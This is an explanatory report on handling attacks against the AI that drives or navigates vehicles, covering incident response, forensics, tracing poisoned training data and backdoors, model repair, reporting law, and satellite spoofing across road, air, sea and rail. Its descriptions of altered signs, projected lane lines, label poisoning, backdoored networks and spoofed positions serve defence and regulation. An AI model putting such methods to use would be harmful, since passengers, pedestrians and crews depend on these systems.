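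Bringing a fleet in by stages is usually safer. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. On 18 November 2026, it reduced its Bay Area fleet ahead of a storm before pausing the service. One car still blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026). A parked fleet also needs power. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes how idling robotaxis ran out of battery in a traffic jam in July 2026 and blocked the road for hours. Neither the storm disruption nor the battery failures were malicious.

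In a staged halt, the shuttles take on no more passengers, drive slowly to the next stop, let everyone off and return to the depot two at a time. This might take half an hour, and the attack can continue in the meantime. An immediate halt makes sense only if driving on is more dangerous than stopping at once, for instance because every shuttle is running an altered network that fails to detect pedestrians. Even then, the lidar brake may let each shuttle creep to the kerb.

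### Deliberate interference so far

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed malicious attack on the AI that drives a road vehicle in service. The closest public cases are protests and pranks.

In July 2023, activists disabled driverless taxis in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on them (KQED, *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*). This was an attack if deliberate interference with driving counts as one, but nobody altered a model or made a car drive dangerously. In 2025, a group overloaded Waymo's ride service by ordering 50 cars to the same dead-end street, without tampering with the driving software. KFI AM 640's *Tech Prankster Sends 50 Waymo Cars to San Francisco Dead End* (2025) reports that Waymo disabled rides within two blocks until the next morning and kept the rest of the city in service.

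Ordinary cybercrime against the car industry is common by comparison. VicOne's *Situational Awareness Report* (2026) counts 477 incidents in the second quarter of 2026, but most were in company IT systems, so the total is weak evidence of danger on the road.

Some attacks on perception systems may have gone unconfirmed, because a successful attack can look like an ordinary driving error, and a company that suspects an attack may be unable to prove it.

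### The first hours: contain the problem and save the evidence

The operator's staff first help anyone still in danger, including passengers in a stopped vehicle. Then they ask whether the same incident could happen to another shuttle, and choose the smallest restriction that would prevent it.

| What the operator knows | Restriction |
|---|---|
| The errors occur at one place | Avoid that stretch |
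| The errors occur in one shuttle | Withdraw it, but keep its computers switched on |
| One function is unreliable | Disable that function and drive more slowly without it |
| Every shuttle with the current network could be affected | Bring the fleet in by stages |
| Someone may have stolen a signing key | Block all updates, then check which software each shuttle is running |

The control room needs written authority to take each of these steps without waiting for a director. Its staff should also know who may give them orders. San Francisco officials expect Waymo to obey geofences, electronic boundaries that keep vehicles away from an emergency scene. A geofence order can save lives, but an attacker who forged one could empty or block a street, so the operator must be able to authenticate it.

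Evidence starts to disappear immediately after an incident. A restart clears the computer's working memory, and an update replaces the neural network that investigators need. Staff should therefore copy the memory first, then the logs and raw recordings, and record a hash of each copy and the name of the person who made the copy. Each shuttle overwrites unmarked recordings after 72 hours, so the operator also has to save recordings from other shuttles that passed the same place.

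Alterations to a sign can vanish even sooner. The attacker may peel off stickers, rain may wash off paint, and a street cleaner may remove either. A projected image leaves no trace once the projector is off. Someone should go there within the hour and photograph the sign from the height of the shuttle's camera, in similar light if possible. If the sign is still dangerous, the operator closes the stretch to its shuttles while the sign's owner takes it down and keeps it as evidence. Shuttle recordings can narrow down when the sign was altered. If one shuttle read it correctly at 14:10 and the next misread it at 14:25, the police need only those 15 minutes of video from nearby cameras.

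### An attack or an ordinary error?

The most useful early test is to run a verified copy of the network on the saved camera images. If the copy detects the pedestrian who was missing from the shuttle's object list, something went wrong after the camera recorded her. An intruder may have deleted her from the list, or the onboard computer may have a fault. If the copy also misses her, the cause is in the scene or the network.

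| Cause | Likely traces | Harmless causes with similar traces |
|---|---|---|
| Altered sign or wall pattern | The pattern in the video; the same error on replay | Dirt, an advertisement, a reflection |
| Projected image or false sensor signal | A short conflict between sensors; nothing at the scene | Low sun, tall buildings |
| Intruder on the onboard network | Unknown logins; an object list that replay does not reproduce | A software bug, a clock fault |
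| Flood of messages | Slow processing and missing frames | An overheated computer, a loose cable |
| Poisoned data or a backdoor | The same failure in every vehicle with one version; odd edits in the labelling log | Too few training examples of that kind |

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* offers measurements for some of these rows. In each run, small camera-guided vehicles drove normally for five seconds and then under attack for eight. Delaying or dropping frames lowered the frame rate but barely affected the steering. False lane lines from a projector sent the vehicles far off course while processing time stayed close to normal. One digital attack affected both steering and processing time, the latter because the vehicle's own computer had to calculate a new disturbance as it drove, which would not be necessary with a sticker designed in advance.

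These results help an investigator recognise a flood of messages, but not tell a projected line from an ordinary steering error by the network, because the timing stays normal in both cases. The vehicles had one camera and no defences, and moved at only one to two metres a second.

A suspicious object found where it could have caused the error may still be innocent. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes a Tesla that braked hard because it recognised a stop sign on a roadside billboard. Replay would have reproduced the error but not shown whether anyone intended it. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as video of someone attaching a suspicious pattern, or the same pattern at several junctions. A valid software signature does not rule out an attack. VicOne reports that researchers installed unauthorised software on a 2021 vehicle through its USB port, because the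 vehicle accepted updates signed with publicly available test keys.

Much of the evidence lies outside the vehicle, a trend that *The Role of Vehicles in Digital Forensic Investigations* (2026) also notes. The shuttle's investigators may need the operator's login records, the map supplier's changes and the model supplier's training logs. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating systems of AI agents, suggests how companies can preserve such records without revealing them. Each company regularly publishes a hash of its log, much as the shuttle sends hashes to a separate server, and hands over the contents only if the law requires it. The hashes take little storage, so they can be kept for years even if the company deletes the contents sooner.

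*HANSARD* also grades evidence and limits what investigators may conclude from each grade. Investigators cannot later replace records that nobody kept, and naming a culprit on weak evidence leads to confident false accusations. The shuttle's report should therefore separate "the network misread the sign", "someone altered the sign" and "this person did it", and give the evidence for each.

### Weeks: finding the cause

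Engineers can find which component caused a collision by replaying the drive in simulation and correcting one output at a time. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) illustrates this with an accident from a US government investigation. The vehicle mistook a pedestrian for a stationary vehicle and planned a path around her. It followed that path correctly, which rules out the control layer. The engineers then ask whether the collision would still have happened if the vehicle had recognised the pedestrian, or if it had predicted her movement correctly. If either correction alone prevents the collision, they can repair either recognition or prediction.

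Tracing a fault to the training data is harder. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) describes methods that start from one misclassified input and search for the training examples responsible. One method repeatedly groups the examples and discards the groups that did not contribute to the error, and another estimates how much each example influenced the error. Both worked less well when the training data was unbalanced. The shuttle's data is very unbalanced, since few of the pedestrians in it carry large umbrellas.

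Finding who supplied the bad data may be enough. *UTrace* (2024) ranks the contributors to a shared model by their likely responsibility for an error. The tests covered ten poisoning attacks, mostly with ten contributors, of whom one to four were malicious. They also covered harmless errors, which matters because an honest contractor who labelled an unusual district could otherwise come under suspicion. The shuttle's team could use such a ranking to decide whose labels to recheck first, but not as proof against anyone.

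Automatic screening can fail completely without warning. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a method that groups training images by the activity they produce inside a network. On chest X-rays, it flagged 466 to 471 of the 471 poisoned images in each of five runs, with no false alarms. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it flagged none in any run, although half the images in the attacked class were poisoned. A safeguard in the method suppressed the result, perhaps because the two groups were about the same size, but the study did not confirm this explanation. The shuttle's team should therefore test the screening on planted examples first, as it does with its backdoor scanner.

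### Repairing a model

Retraining a network to correct one mistake can cause others because it changes millions of parameters together, whereas a programmer can patch a missing length check by changing a few lines and leaving the rest of the program alone. Engineers therefore need to compare the old and new networks image by image as well as by their totals. Suppose the old network misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians in a test and the retrained one misses 90. The new network may have corrected 60 of the old misses and added 50 new ones. If most of the new misses are children at dusk, the team should not release the new network, even though it misses fewer pedestrians in total.

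Returning to the previous network is quicker, but that network may have the same fault. Suppose the labelling log dates the first false edit to 10 April, and the manufacturer trained version 12 in March, version 13 in May and version 14 in July. Versions 13 and 14 both learned from false labels, so the team has to go back to version 12. Correcting the labels and continuing training from version 14 would also be a mistake, because the new network might keep what version 14 learned from the false labels.

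Reinstalling version 12 brings back every weakness that the later versions corrected. The installation may also fail, because many update systems block old software to stop attackers from reinstalling a vulnerable version. In that case, the manufacturer has to sign the old network again as a new release. It should practise this before an incident and check that the old network still works with the current map and cameras.

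If every version is suspect, the manufacturer can clean the data and retrain from scratch. *SCR* (2026) describes a way to look for poisoned images by comparing them with a small set of labelled images known to be clean. The method assumes an attacker who contributes data but does not control the training, much like the intruder in the umbrella attack. It was designed for a backdoor that makes a network output one chosen label, so it may not detect images in which someone has removed the labels from pedestrians. The manufacturer must also have kept a trustworthy reference set, preferably offline and out of reach of the labelling tool.

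Other methods try to repair the trained network itself. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) calculates, for each class, the smallest change inside the network that would move images into that class. As in a backdoor scan, an unusually small change points to the attacked class. The method computes z = (s − μ)/σ for each class, where s is the size of the change and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of s across all classes, and looks for a very low z. It then uses the result to fine-tune the network. The threshold for z has to suit the number of classes. With only four classes, z can never fall below −√3 (about −1.73), so a threshold of −2 would never flag anything.

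After any repair, the team repeats the security tests and the trial on an empty shuttle. Until the network has passed both, a restriction such as a lower speed or a route that avoids the troublesome junction has to keep people safe. UN Regulation 156 governs the update process, and the Vehicle Certification Agency names ISO 24089 as the closest standard. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that newer EU rules also allow authorities to retest vehicles already on the market.

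### Who must hear about it, and when

UN Regulation 155, as published on EUR-Lex, requires the manufacturer to report the results of its monitoring, including new attacks, at least once a year or "more frequently if relevant", and to deal with threats that need a response "within a reasonable timeframe". It sets no deadline in hours. An attack that injures someone is clearly relevant, so the manufacturer should inform the authority straight away. If the reporting or the response is inadequate, the authority may withdraw the certificate for the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system. Regulation 185 will add reports from in-service monitoring once it is in force.

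The EU's NIS2 directive, which sets cybersecurity duties for important sectors, is much stricter about time. It covers larger vehicle manufacturers and operators of intelligent transport systems, among others. Whether it covers the shuttle's operator depends on the company's size, its services and national law. Companies must report incidents in stages (SpringLex, 2022). In the early warning, the company has to indicate whether it suspects a malicious act, so it can't wait until it is certain. The later notification adds a first assessment of severity and any technical traces of the attack.

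The US has no single equivalent for road vehicles. NHTSA's standing order on automated driving, as amended in 2025, requires crash reports, and a separate rule covers safety defects. An attack that causes neither a crash nor a known defect may not have to be reported under either. A 2022 law on critical infrastructure requires major cyber incidents to be reported within 72 hours, but that requirement depends on a final rule from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers should check whether the rule is in force and applies to them.

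| Rule | Recipient | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155, monitoring | Approval authority or its technical service | Results of monitoring, including new attacks | At least yearly, sooner if relevant |
| UN Regulation 155, modifications | Approval authority | A change that affects cybersecurity performance, possibly including a retrained network | No fixed number of days |
| NIS2, early warning | National incident response team or other authority | A significant incident | 24 hours after becoming aware |
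| NIS2, notification | Same | Same | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| NIS2, final report | Same | Same | One month after the notification |
| US standing order | NHTSA | A serious crash with automated driving in use, such as one that kills someone | 5 days after learning of it |
| US defect rule | NHTSA | The manufacturer determines that a safety defect exists | 5 working days |

If someone copied the raw recordings, EU data protection law may require another report within 72 hours. The Commission has proposed a single channel for reports under several EU laws. The proposal would not change the NIS2 deadlines, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*.

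NIS2's definition of an incident does not clearly cover attacks on perception. It concerns data and the services of computer systems, and a company could argue that a sticker on a public sign compromised neither. The operator can report the attack before settling that question, because the directive (available on EUR-Lex) lets companies report incidents and near misses voluntarily, including companies it does not otherwise cover. A voluntary report creates no additional obligations.

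### Disclosure and information sharing

In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a vulnerability tells the manufacturer privately and gives it time to respond before publishing. The manufacturer confirms the finding, informs any suppliers, prepares a fix and agrees on a publication date. Ninety days is common for software, but it may be too short for a perception network that needs new training data and another round of track tests.

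A software patch stops a published attack on every computer that installs it, but a published printable pattern may keep working on other manufacturers' vehicles. Withholding everything would leave those manufacturers unable to test their own vehicles. A reasonable compromise is to publish the affected versions, the conditions under which the attack works and the temporary protection, and to send the pattern only to companies that need it.

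Manufacturers and suppliers use Auto-ISAC, the car industry's information sharing and analysis centre, to share information about threats and vulnerabilities in confidence. NIS2 requires EU countries to make voluntary sharing possible, including about near misses. Companies usually exchange indicators such as a server's address or the hash of a malicious file, which don't help against an altered sign. The shuttle's team should instead share the image, the type of network, the distance, the lighting and the wrong output.

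CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) is a voluntary guide to reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities to the agency and its partners. Its checklists can help the team decide what to put in a report. It mainly covers information sharing, so the operator still needs its own plan for stopping vehicles, and the manufacturer needs one for replacing a network.

### A timed exercise for the shuttle

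In this exercise, a facilitator reveals one event at a time to the operator, the manufacturer and the road authority. The scenario uses one of the risks the team accepted, a temporary stop sign that is not on the map.

| Time | Event | Sound decision | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 16:42 | A shuttle passes a temporary stop sign without slowing. A cyclist swerves, falls and breaks her wrist. No monitor raised an alarm | Call an ambulance, secure the scene and save the raw recordings | Restarting the shuttle to clear the road |
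| 16:50 | Three more shuttles are due to use the street | Send them another way | Halting all ten in rush-hour traffic |
| 17:30 | An employee arrives to photograph the sign, but the road crew has taken it away | Ask the crew's firm to keep it untouched; save recordings from earlier trips | Assuming that the evidence is lost |
| 18:30 | Replay reproduces the error. An earlier recording shows the same sign without a shiny label, and the network reads it correctly | Record a suspected attack; keep all shuttles away from temporary signs | Announcing that hackers attacked the shuttle |
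| Wednesday, before 16:42 | The cause is still unknown | Send the early warning and state the suspicion | Waiting for proof |
| Thursday | The firm explains that its inspector attached the label | Correct the record and tell the authorities | Closing the case because nobody meant any harm |
| Week 3 | A retrained network reads labelled signs but misses more cyclists at dusk | Reject it and keep the restriction | Releasing it because its average score rose |
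| Week 7 | A second retrained network passes every test | Notify the approval authority, then try the network on one empty shuttle | Updating the whole fleet overnight |

The facilitator should time each decision. If the control room takes 12 minutes to find out who is authorized to divert a shuttle, another may already have passed the sign. It also helps to remove something the plan relies on, such as the manager with the password to the recordings.

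The cause was harmless, but an attacker could produce the same error by copying the label. On the points scale in ISO/SAE 21434, this takes less than a day (0 points), no special skill (0), public knowledge (0), a few minutes at the sign (1) and ordinary equipment (0). The total is 1, so feasibility is high. The team had rated the risk for temporary signs at 3 to 5 and now sets it at 5. It also drops the assumption that the operator learns of all roadworks before the day's first trip, because nobody had reported these.

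## Adapting the work to aircraft, drones, ships and trains

Most of the shuttle's fallbacks end with the vehicle slowing to a stop. An airliner in flight can't stop, and a large ship may need several kilometres to do so. Teams that protect these vehicles can keep much of the shuttle team's procedure, but they have to rework the steps that depend on a quick stop, a quick update or a person who can step in.

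### Four differences from the road

| Vehicle | Can it stop safely? | How long does approval take? | Who can intervene? | How much depends on satellite positioning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | Yes, within about 6 metres at 20 km/h | Weeks or months for a retrained network | A remote worker | A moderate amount; lidar and wheel sensors are a backup |
| Airliner | No, it has to reach a runway | Years for a new type | Two pilots | Much of navigation and terrain warning; inertial sensors and radio beacons are a backup |
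| Small drone | It can hover or land while the battery lasts | Depends on the risk of the flight | A remote pilot, if the radio link works | Nearly everything on simple models |
| Ship | Slowly, and then it drifts | Surveyors approve each ship | The crew or a shore control centre | Charts and the position it broadcasts; radar and lookouts are a backup |
| Train | Yes, but a fast train needs kilometres | Often years for signalling | The driver, the signaller and automatic train protection | Usually little; trains use track beacons and wheel sensors |

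The early steps carry over best. A ship's security team can still check every asset against confidentiality, integrity and availability, draw attack trees, and run white-box attacks on the perception network, even though that network has to find buoys instead of pedestrians. The four differences mostly affect how teams rate harm, choose a fallback and respond to an incident.

An aircraft's minimal-risk condition is being on the ground, which may be an hour or more away. Its fallback has to work for all of that time without the component under attack, whereas the shuttle's has to work for a few seconds. Ships have a similar problem because they need a long distance to stop. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, normally allows a ship up to 15 times its own length to stop with its engines in reverse, which is 4.5 kilometres for a 300-metre ship.

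A train travelling at 300 kilometres per hour needs about 3.5 kilometres to stop if it brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It can at least stop on its own track, but an attacker may want to force it to stop. In August 2023, someone halted about 20 trains in Poland by broadcasting the emergency stop signal of the railway's analogue radio, which had no authentication. The attack needed no AI and no access to a train. If a railway adds a camera that stops trains for obstacles, its team should treat false obstacles as another way for an attacker to cause the same disruption.

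Slow approval gives attackers more time. In the EU, an application to certify a new large aeroplane stays valid for five years, and researchers may publish many new attacks in that time. The operator therefore needs restrictions it can introduce within hours, such as switching off an AI landing aid at one airport, while the manufacturer works on a new neural network.

### Part-IS, the EU's aviation security rules

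The EU's aviation information security rules, known as Part-IS, consist of two Commission regulations. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives their starting dates, and *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity*, by the law firm Jones Day, explains whom each covers.

| Regulation | Applies from | Organisations covered include |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated Regulation 2022/1645 | 16 October 2025 | Airport operators, aircraft designers and manufacturers |
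| Implementing Regulation 2023/203 | 22 February 2026 | Airlines, maintenance and training organisations, air navigation services, authorities |

Each organisation must run an information security management system. EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-IS.AR Issue 1, Amendment 1* (2025) describes this as a systematic way to protect information assets so that the organisation can meet its operational and safety objectives. The organisation must assess risks that could affect safety, detect and recover from incidents, consider its suppliers, and report certain incidents and vulnerabilities, normally within 72 hours of learning of them.

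Part-IS requires a management system similar to the one UN Regulation 155 requires of car manufacturers, but it applies to more kinds of organisation. A shuttle operator gets most of its security duties from its contract with the manufacturer, whereas Part-IS places duties directly on airlines and the companies that maintain their aircraft. Separate certification rules cover the security of the aircraft's systems and networks.

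Organisations had to have present and suitable procedures by February 2026, and Jones Day reports that they have until August 2027 to show that these are operational and effective. In December 2026, an airline can therefore have an approved incident plan that it has never shown to work. A manufacturer that relies on the airline to report strange behaviour by an AI system should rehearse that reporting with the airline now.

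Part-IS contains no specific requirements for machine learning, but its definition of information security is broad enough to include it. *Introduction to Part-IS* (Bandieri and Martini, 2025) lists unauthorised modification and destruction among the things an organisation must prevent, and someone who relabels training images modifies information. Because the rules apply to whole organisations, the labelling server is also harder to overlook than under ISO/SAE 21434, where the analysis starts from the vehicle. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for EASA's AI rules, includes Part-IS and the drone regulations among the laws to amend.

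### What EASA proposes for machine learning

In its paper for a regulators' conference in Kuala Lumpur, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems into four levels by how they share work with people. The attacks in the last column are illustrations.

| Level | Role of the AI | What an attacker might achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without a link to decisions | Hide a pattern in safety reports |
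| 1 | Assists a person who decides | Recommend an unsuitable airport to the crew |
| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | Start a wrong manoeuvre before the crew reacts |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention | Misdirect a drone that nobody is watching |

At Level 1, the pilot can reject bad advice, but only if something reveals that it is bad. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes one of the systems that EASA examined at its AI conference in September 2026, which helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. Its developer wants the crew to be able to trace the software's reasoning. This helps if the reasoning contains a visible mistake, but may not if an attacker has falsified the weather data behind it. EASA's paper also warns that simply putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough.

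The first formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA accepted comments on the draft from 10 November 2025 to 10 March 2026, according to its consultation list. The draft covers Levels 1 and 2 and systems that learn from labelled or unlabelled data, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA plans to cover reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and generative AI later.

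EASA wrote the proposal in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These include Article 15, which covers poisoning and evasion, so both attacks fall within the proposal's purpose. As with cars, the Act takes effect in aviation through the sector's own law. EASA's earlier guidance for Levels 1 and 2 is more specific. Applicants have to identify the security risks that machine learning introduces and that could affect safety, document how they treat them, and verify that the treatment works. In a draft of that guidance, EASA adjusts these objectives to the level of risk.

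A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to apply the general specifications to each area of aviation, such as flight operations or drones. Ryan reports that by 10 September, EASA had not published its responses to the comments on the first proposal or issued the second. The closest thing to a successor is a draft concept paper from June 2026, in which EASA (2026) extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, where the person responsible may be remote or absent. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August. A concept paper is guidance, so a drone manufacturer can use it to prepare but can't get a certificate by following it.

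The conference paper gives the clearest indication of what authorities will ask about security. They should find out how the applicant protected its datasets and how it will detect and manage cyber threats after deployment. EASA also proposes that an AI-based tool may not need qualification, the formal demonstration that it works reliably, if someone fully and independently checks its output. The tool does need qualification if a safety-related activity relies on unchecked output. Under this rule, an automatic labelling tool whose labels nobody reviews would need qualification, which might have prevented the umbrella attack.

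None of these questions specifies how strong an attack a network must withstand, and existing software certification doesn't either. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, engineers trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and each part of the code back to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that this fails for a neural network because training sets all the weights together, so no engineer can point to the ones that implement "detect the runway". A dedicated standard, ED-324, had a target date of December 2026. Until authorities accept such a standard, an applicant has to agree with them on what evidence replaces the trace.

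### Ships

The IMO has been developing a code for maritime autonomous surface ships, the MASS Code. Under its 2025 timetable, a voluntary version was due in May 2026, followed by a period of gathering experience with it. A mandatory version is due by July 2030 and would take effect in January 2032. Until then, an autonomous cargo ship depends mainly on the approval of its flag state, the country where it is registered.

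The code is goal-based, so it sets the result a ship must achieve and leaves the method largely open. It covers areas such as software, communication links and remote operation. A designer still has to decide how to protect the training data for a collision-avoidance system and agree with the flag state on the evidence.

Classification societies, private organisations that check the design and condition of ships, set more detailed rules. Their international association, IACS, has two cyber requirements for ships contracted for construction from 1 July 2024. E26 covers the whole ship and requires measures to identify and protect assets, detect attacks, respond to them and recover. E27 covers the individual computer systems that suppliers deliver. It lists 30 security capabilities, such as user accounts and protection against malicious code, and 11 more for systems that connect to untrusted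 networks.

E26 and E27 don't set requirements for machine learning. A supplier could deliver an obstacle detector that has all 41 security capabilities listed in E27 and a backdoor in its weights. E26 is still useful to an AI team because it requires an inventory of computer systems and a plan for operating without them. The team can add its neural networks, their datasets and their versions to that inventory. Ships built before the cut-off date may not have an inventory at all, and many of them will sail for another 20 years.

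### Trains

European railways use TS 50701, a technical specification that the standards body CENELEC published in 2021 and revised in 2023. It adapts IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems. Engineers divide the railway into zones, such as signalling, train control and passenger wifi, and define every permitted connection between them. They then assign each zone a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse, and level 4 against attackers with sophisticated methods and extensive resources.

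Dividing a train's systems into zones with defined connections helps stop an attacker from moving from the passenger wifi to the brakes, but it works less well for cameras. If a train uses a neural network to detect people on the track, an altered object beside the line can affect the network through the camera, without using any connection the engineers have defined. The team should draw the camera's view as another connection into the train-control zone and identify threats and tests specific to it.

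TS 50701 has no requirements for datasets or trained models. IEC 63452, which builds on it, is the intended international successor. A technical specification isn't law, so railways usually make it binding through contracts. Trains often run for 30 years or more, so a contract should name the edition that applies and say who pays for changes required by a later edition.

The EU AI Act affects ship equipment and trains indirectly, as it does cars and aircraft. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the Act's full title, which lists the directives on marine equipment and railway interoperability among the laws it amends. Until those rules cover AI attacks, teams in both sectors can draw on the general draft standard. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, the standard provides objective criteria for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal,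 which E27's list of capabilities can't provide for a neural network.

### SISMECA

Researchers in Kharkiv and Pisa developed SISMECA, a table-based safety analysis method for drones, ships and satellites. *Security-Informed Safety Analysis of Autonomous Transport Systems Considering AI-Powered Cyberattacks and Protection* derives it from FMECA, a method in which safety engineers list each way a component can fail, along with the effects and their severity. An earlier variant, IMECA, lists intrusions instead of failures. SISMECA adds a separate column for effects on safety, so analysts can focus on the attacks that could hurt someone.

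The table below fills in one row for a surveillance drone. The attack is one of the study's examples, but the details of the harm and the countermeasures are illustrative.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | Someone wants to bring the drone down at a place of their choice |
| Vulnerability | The receiver uses the strongest satellite signal, even if it is false |
| Attack | Jam the link to the ground so that the drone switches to autopilot, then falsify its position |
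| Effect on security | The operator loses control, and the position loses integrity |
| Effect on safety | The drone comes down among people |
| Criticality | Medium probability × high severity: high |
| Countermeasures | Compare the position with cameras and inertial sensors; fit a parachute |
| Who acts | Developer |

Many drones return home when they lose contact with their operator. An attacker who falsifies satellite signals can exploit this safety function, because the drone uses those signals to navigate home.

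Criticality is the probability that an attack succeeds and has its effects, multiplied by the severity of those effects. Analysts place each row in a matrix of probability against severity, coloured green for low risk, yellow for moderate and red for high or unacceptable. An optional third factor measures how hard recovery is. With scores from 1 to 3, a medium probability and high severity give 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 if recovery is easy and 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 if it is hard. Including recovery makes sense for a company that wants its drone back, but a team should leave it out when rating injuries, because restarting a drone quickly doesn't help a person it has hit.

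In the study's ship example, an attacker targets the screens and controls of a shore control centre. The initial risk is high, with medium probability and high severity. Security measures reduce the probability and safety measures reduce the severity. Either alone lowers the risk to medium, and both together lower it to low. The next table applies the same ratings to the drone and compares them with TARA, using illustrative points.

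| Countermeasure | SISMECA | TARA |
|---|---|---|
| None | Medium × high: high | 12 points, high feasibility, severe impact: 5 |
| Position check | Low × high: medium | 31 points, very low feasibility, severe impact: 2 |
| Parachute | Medium × medium: medium | 12 points, high feasibility, moderate impact: 3 |
| Both | Low × medium: low | 31 points, very low feasibility, moderate impact: 1 |

The 12 points are 4 for up to a month of work, 3 for a proficient attacker, 1 for easy access and 4 for specialised equipment. With the position check, the attacker needs up to six months (17 points), expert skill (6) and restricted information about the check (3). The scores for access and equipment stay the same.

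Both methods rate the position check and the parachute best when used together. Separately, SISMECA rates them equally, while TARA rates the check higher. A reviewer can also challenge specific assumptions behind TARA's points, such as whether the work would take more than a month. A rating of "medium probability" is harder to dispute, and for attacks that nobody has yet attempted, it can't be based on frequency.

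SISMECA's advantage is that it assigns responsibility for each countermeasure, which the study divides among the developer, the regulator, the operator and the customer or user. For the drone, the regulator could require receivers that resist false signals, the operator could cancel flights in areas with known interference, and the customer could accept such cancellations in the contract. A TARA by the manufacturer might omit all three measures because the manufacturer can't carry them out itself.

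The study's results on this point are less convincing. In all three examples, developers, regulators and users could each reduce some of the risks, but operators could reduce none. A ship's operator can restrict logins to the shore control centre and train its staff, so this result probably reflects which measures the researchers assigned to each group. The study also calls the jamming and spoofing "AI-powered", although both work without AI. Another team can reuse the columns but should make its own list of what each party can do.

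### Interference with satellite positioning

Ships and aircraft in service already face deliberate interference with satellite positioning. The signals are easy to disturb because they are so weak when they arrive, at roughly 10⁻¹⁶ watts.

A jammed receiver usually loses its position and reports the loss, so the crew knows something is wrong, whereas a spoofed receiver keeps reporting a position that looks normal. An attacker may jam a receiver first and then spoof it, since a receiver that has lost the real signal may pick up the false one when it searches again.

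On an airliner, a false position can spread to other systems. The ground-proximity system may issue a warning to climb when no terrain is near, and false time signals can disrupt the aircraft's clock. Some equipment may not recover until after landing. Pilots who have had several false terrain warnings may also hesitate when one is real.

EASA and the airline association IATA reported in June 2025 that losses of GPS signal on flights increased by 220 per cent between 2021 and 2024. Air traffic was still recovering from the pandemic in 2021, so extra flights may explain part of the rise. The figure also leaves out spoofing in which the receiver never lost its signal. Sweden's transport agency recorded 55 aircraft reports of interference in 2023, and 733 in 2025 up to late August. Such a large increase could hardly be due only to pilots becoming more willing to report interference.

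Such counts don't show how often interference causes an accident. On 17 June 2025, the oil tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided and caught fire near the Strait of Hormuz, where many ships were experiencing heavy interference. Two days earlier, tracking data had falsely placed *Front Eagle* on land in Iran. The energy ministry of the United Arab Emirates said its initial information pointed to a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships, but interference could still have contributed to such a misjudgement, for example by distracting a crew. Investigators could more easily determine whether it did if they had separate logs like the shuttle's.

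Interference isn't an attack on a neural network, but it affects any network that uses satellite positions. The danger depends on how much the network has learned to trust them. Suppose a drone combines a satellite position, with a typical error of 3 metres, and a position from its camera, with a typical error of 12. The standard method weights each source by 1 divided by the square of its error:

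satellite weight = (1/3²) / (1/3² + 1/12²) = 16/17, or about 94 per cent

If a spoofer moves the satellite position by 1,000 metres, the combined position moves by 941. A network trained only on flights without interference may behave similarly, because the satellite position was almost always right in its training data. Like the shuttle, the drone needs a residual test, but one that checks the satellite position against the camera's. The team also has to train and test the network on recordings that include interference.

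Inertial sensors can replace satellite navigation for a limited time, which depends on their quality. An airliner's inertial system typically drifts by about a nautical mile an hour, which is accurate enough to cross an area of interference but not to land. If a cheap drone sensor has a constant error of 0.05 metres per second squared, its position error grows with the square of the time, reaching 2.5 metres after ten seconds and 90 metres after a minute. The drone's fallback should therefore be to land soon at a place its camera can check, while an airliner can continue to an airport that has radio beacons.

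Interference can also damage training data. A company that trains a network to recognise locations from camera images might label each image with the satellite position recorded at that moment. If some of its ships or drones passed through an area of spoofing, the images taken there will have false labels, and the next network will learn from them. The effect is the same as data poisoning, although the spoofer may not have been targeting the company. Before training, engineers should compare each recorded position with the vehicle's inertial data and discard the stretches where the two disagree.
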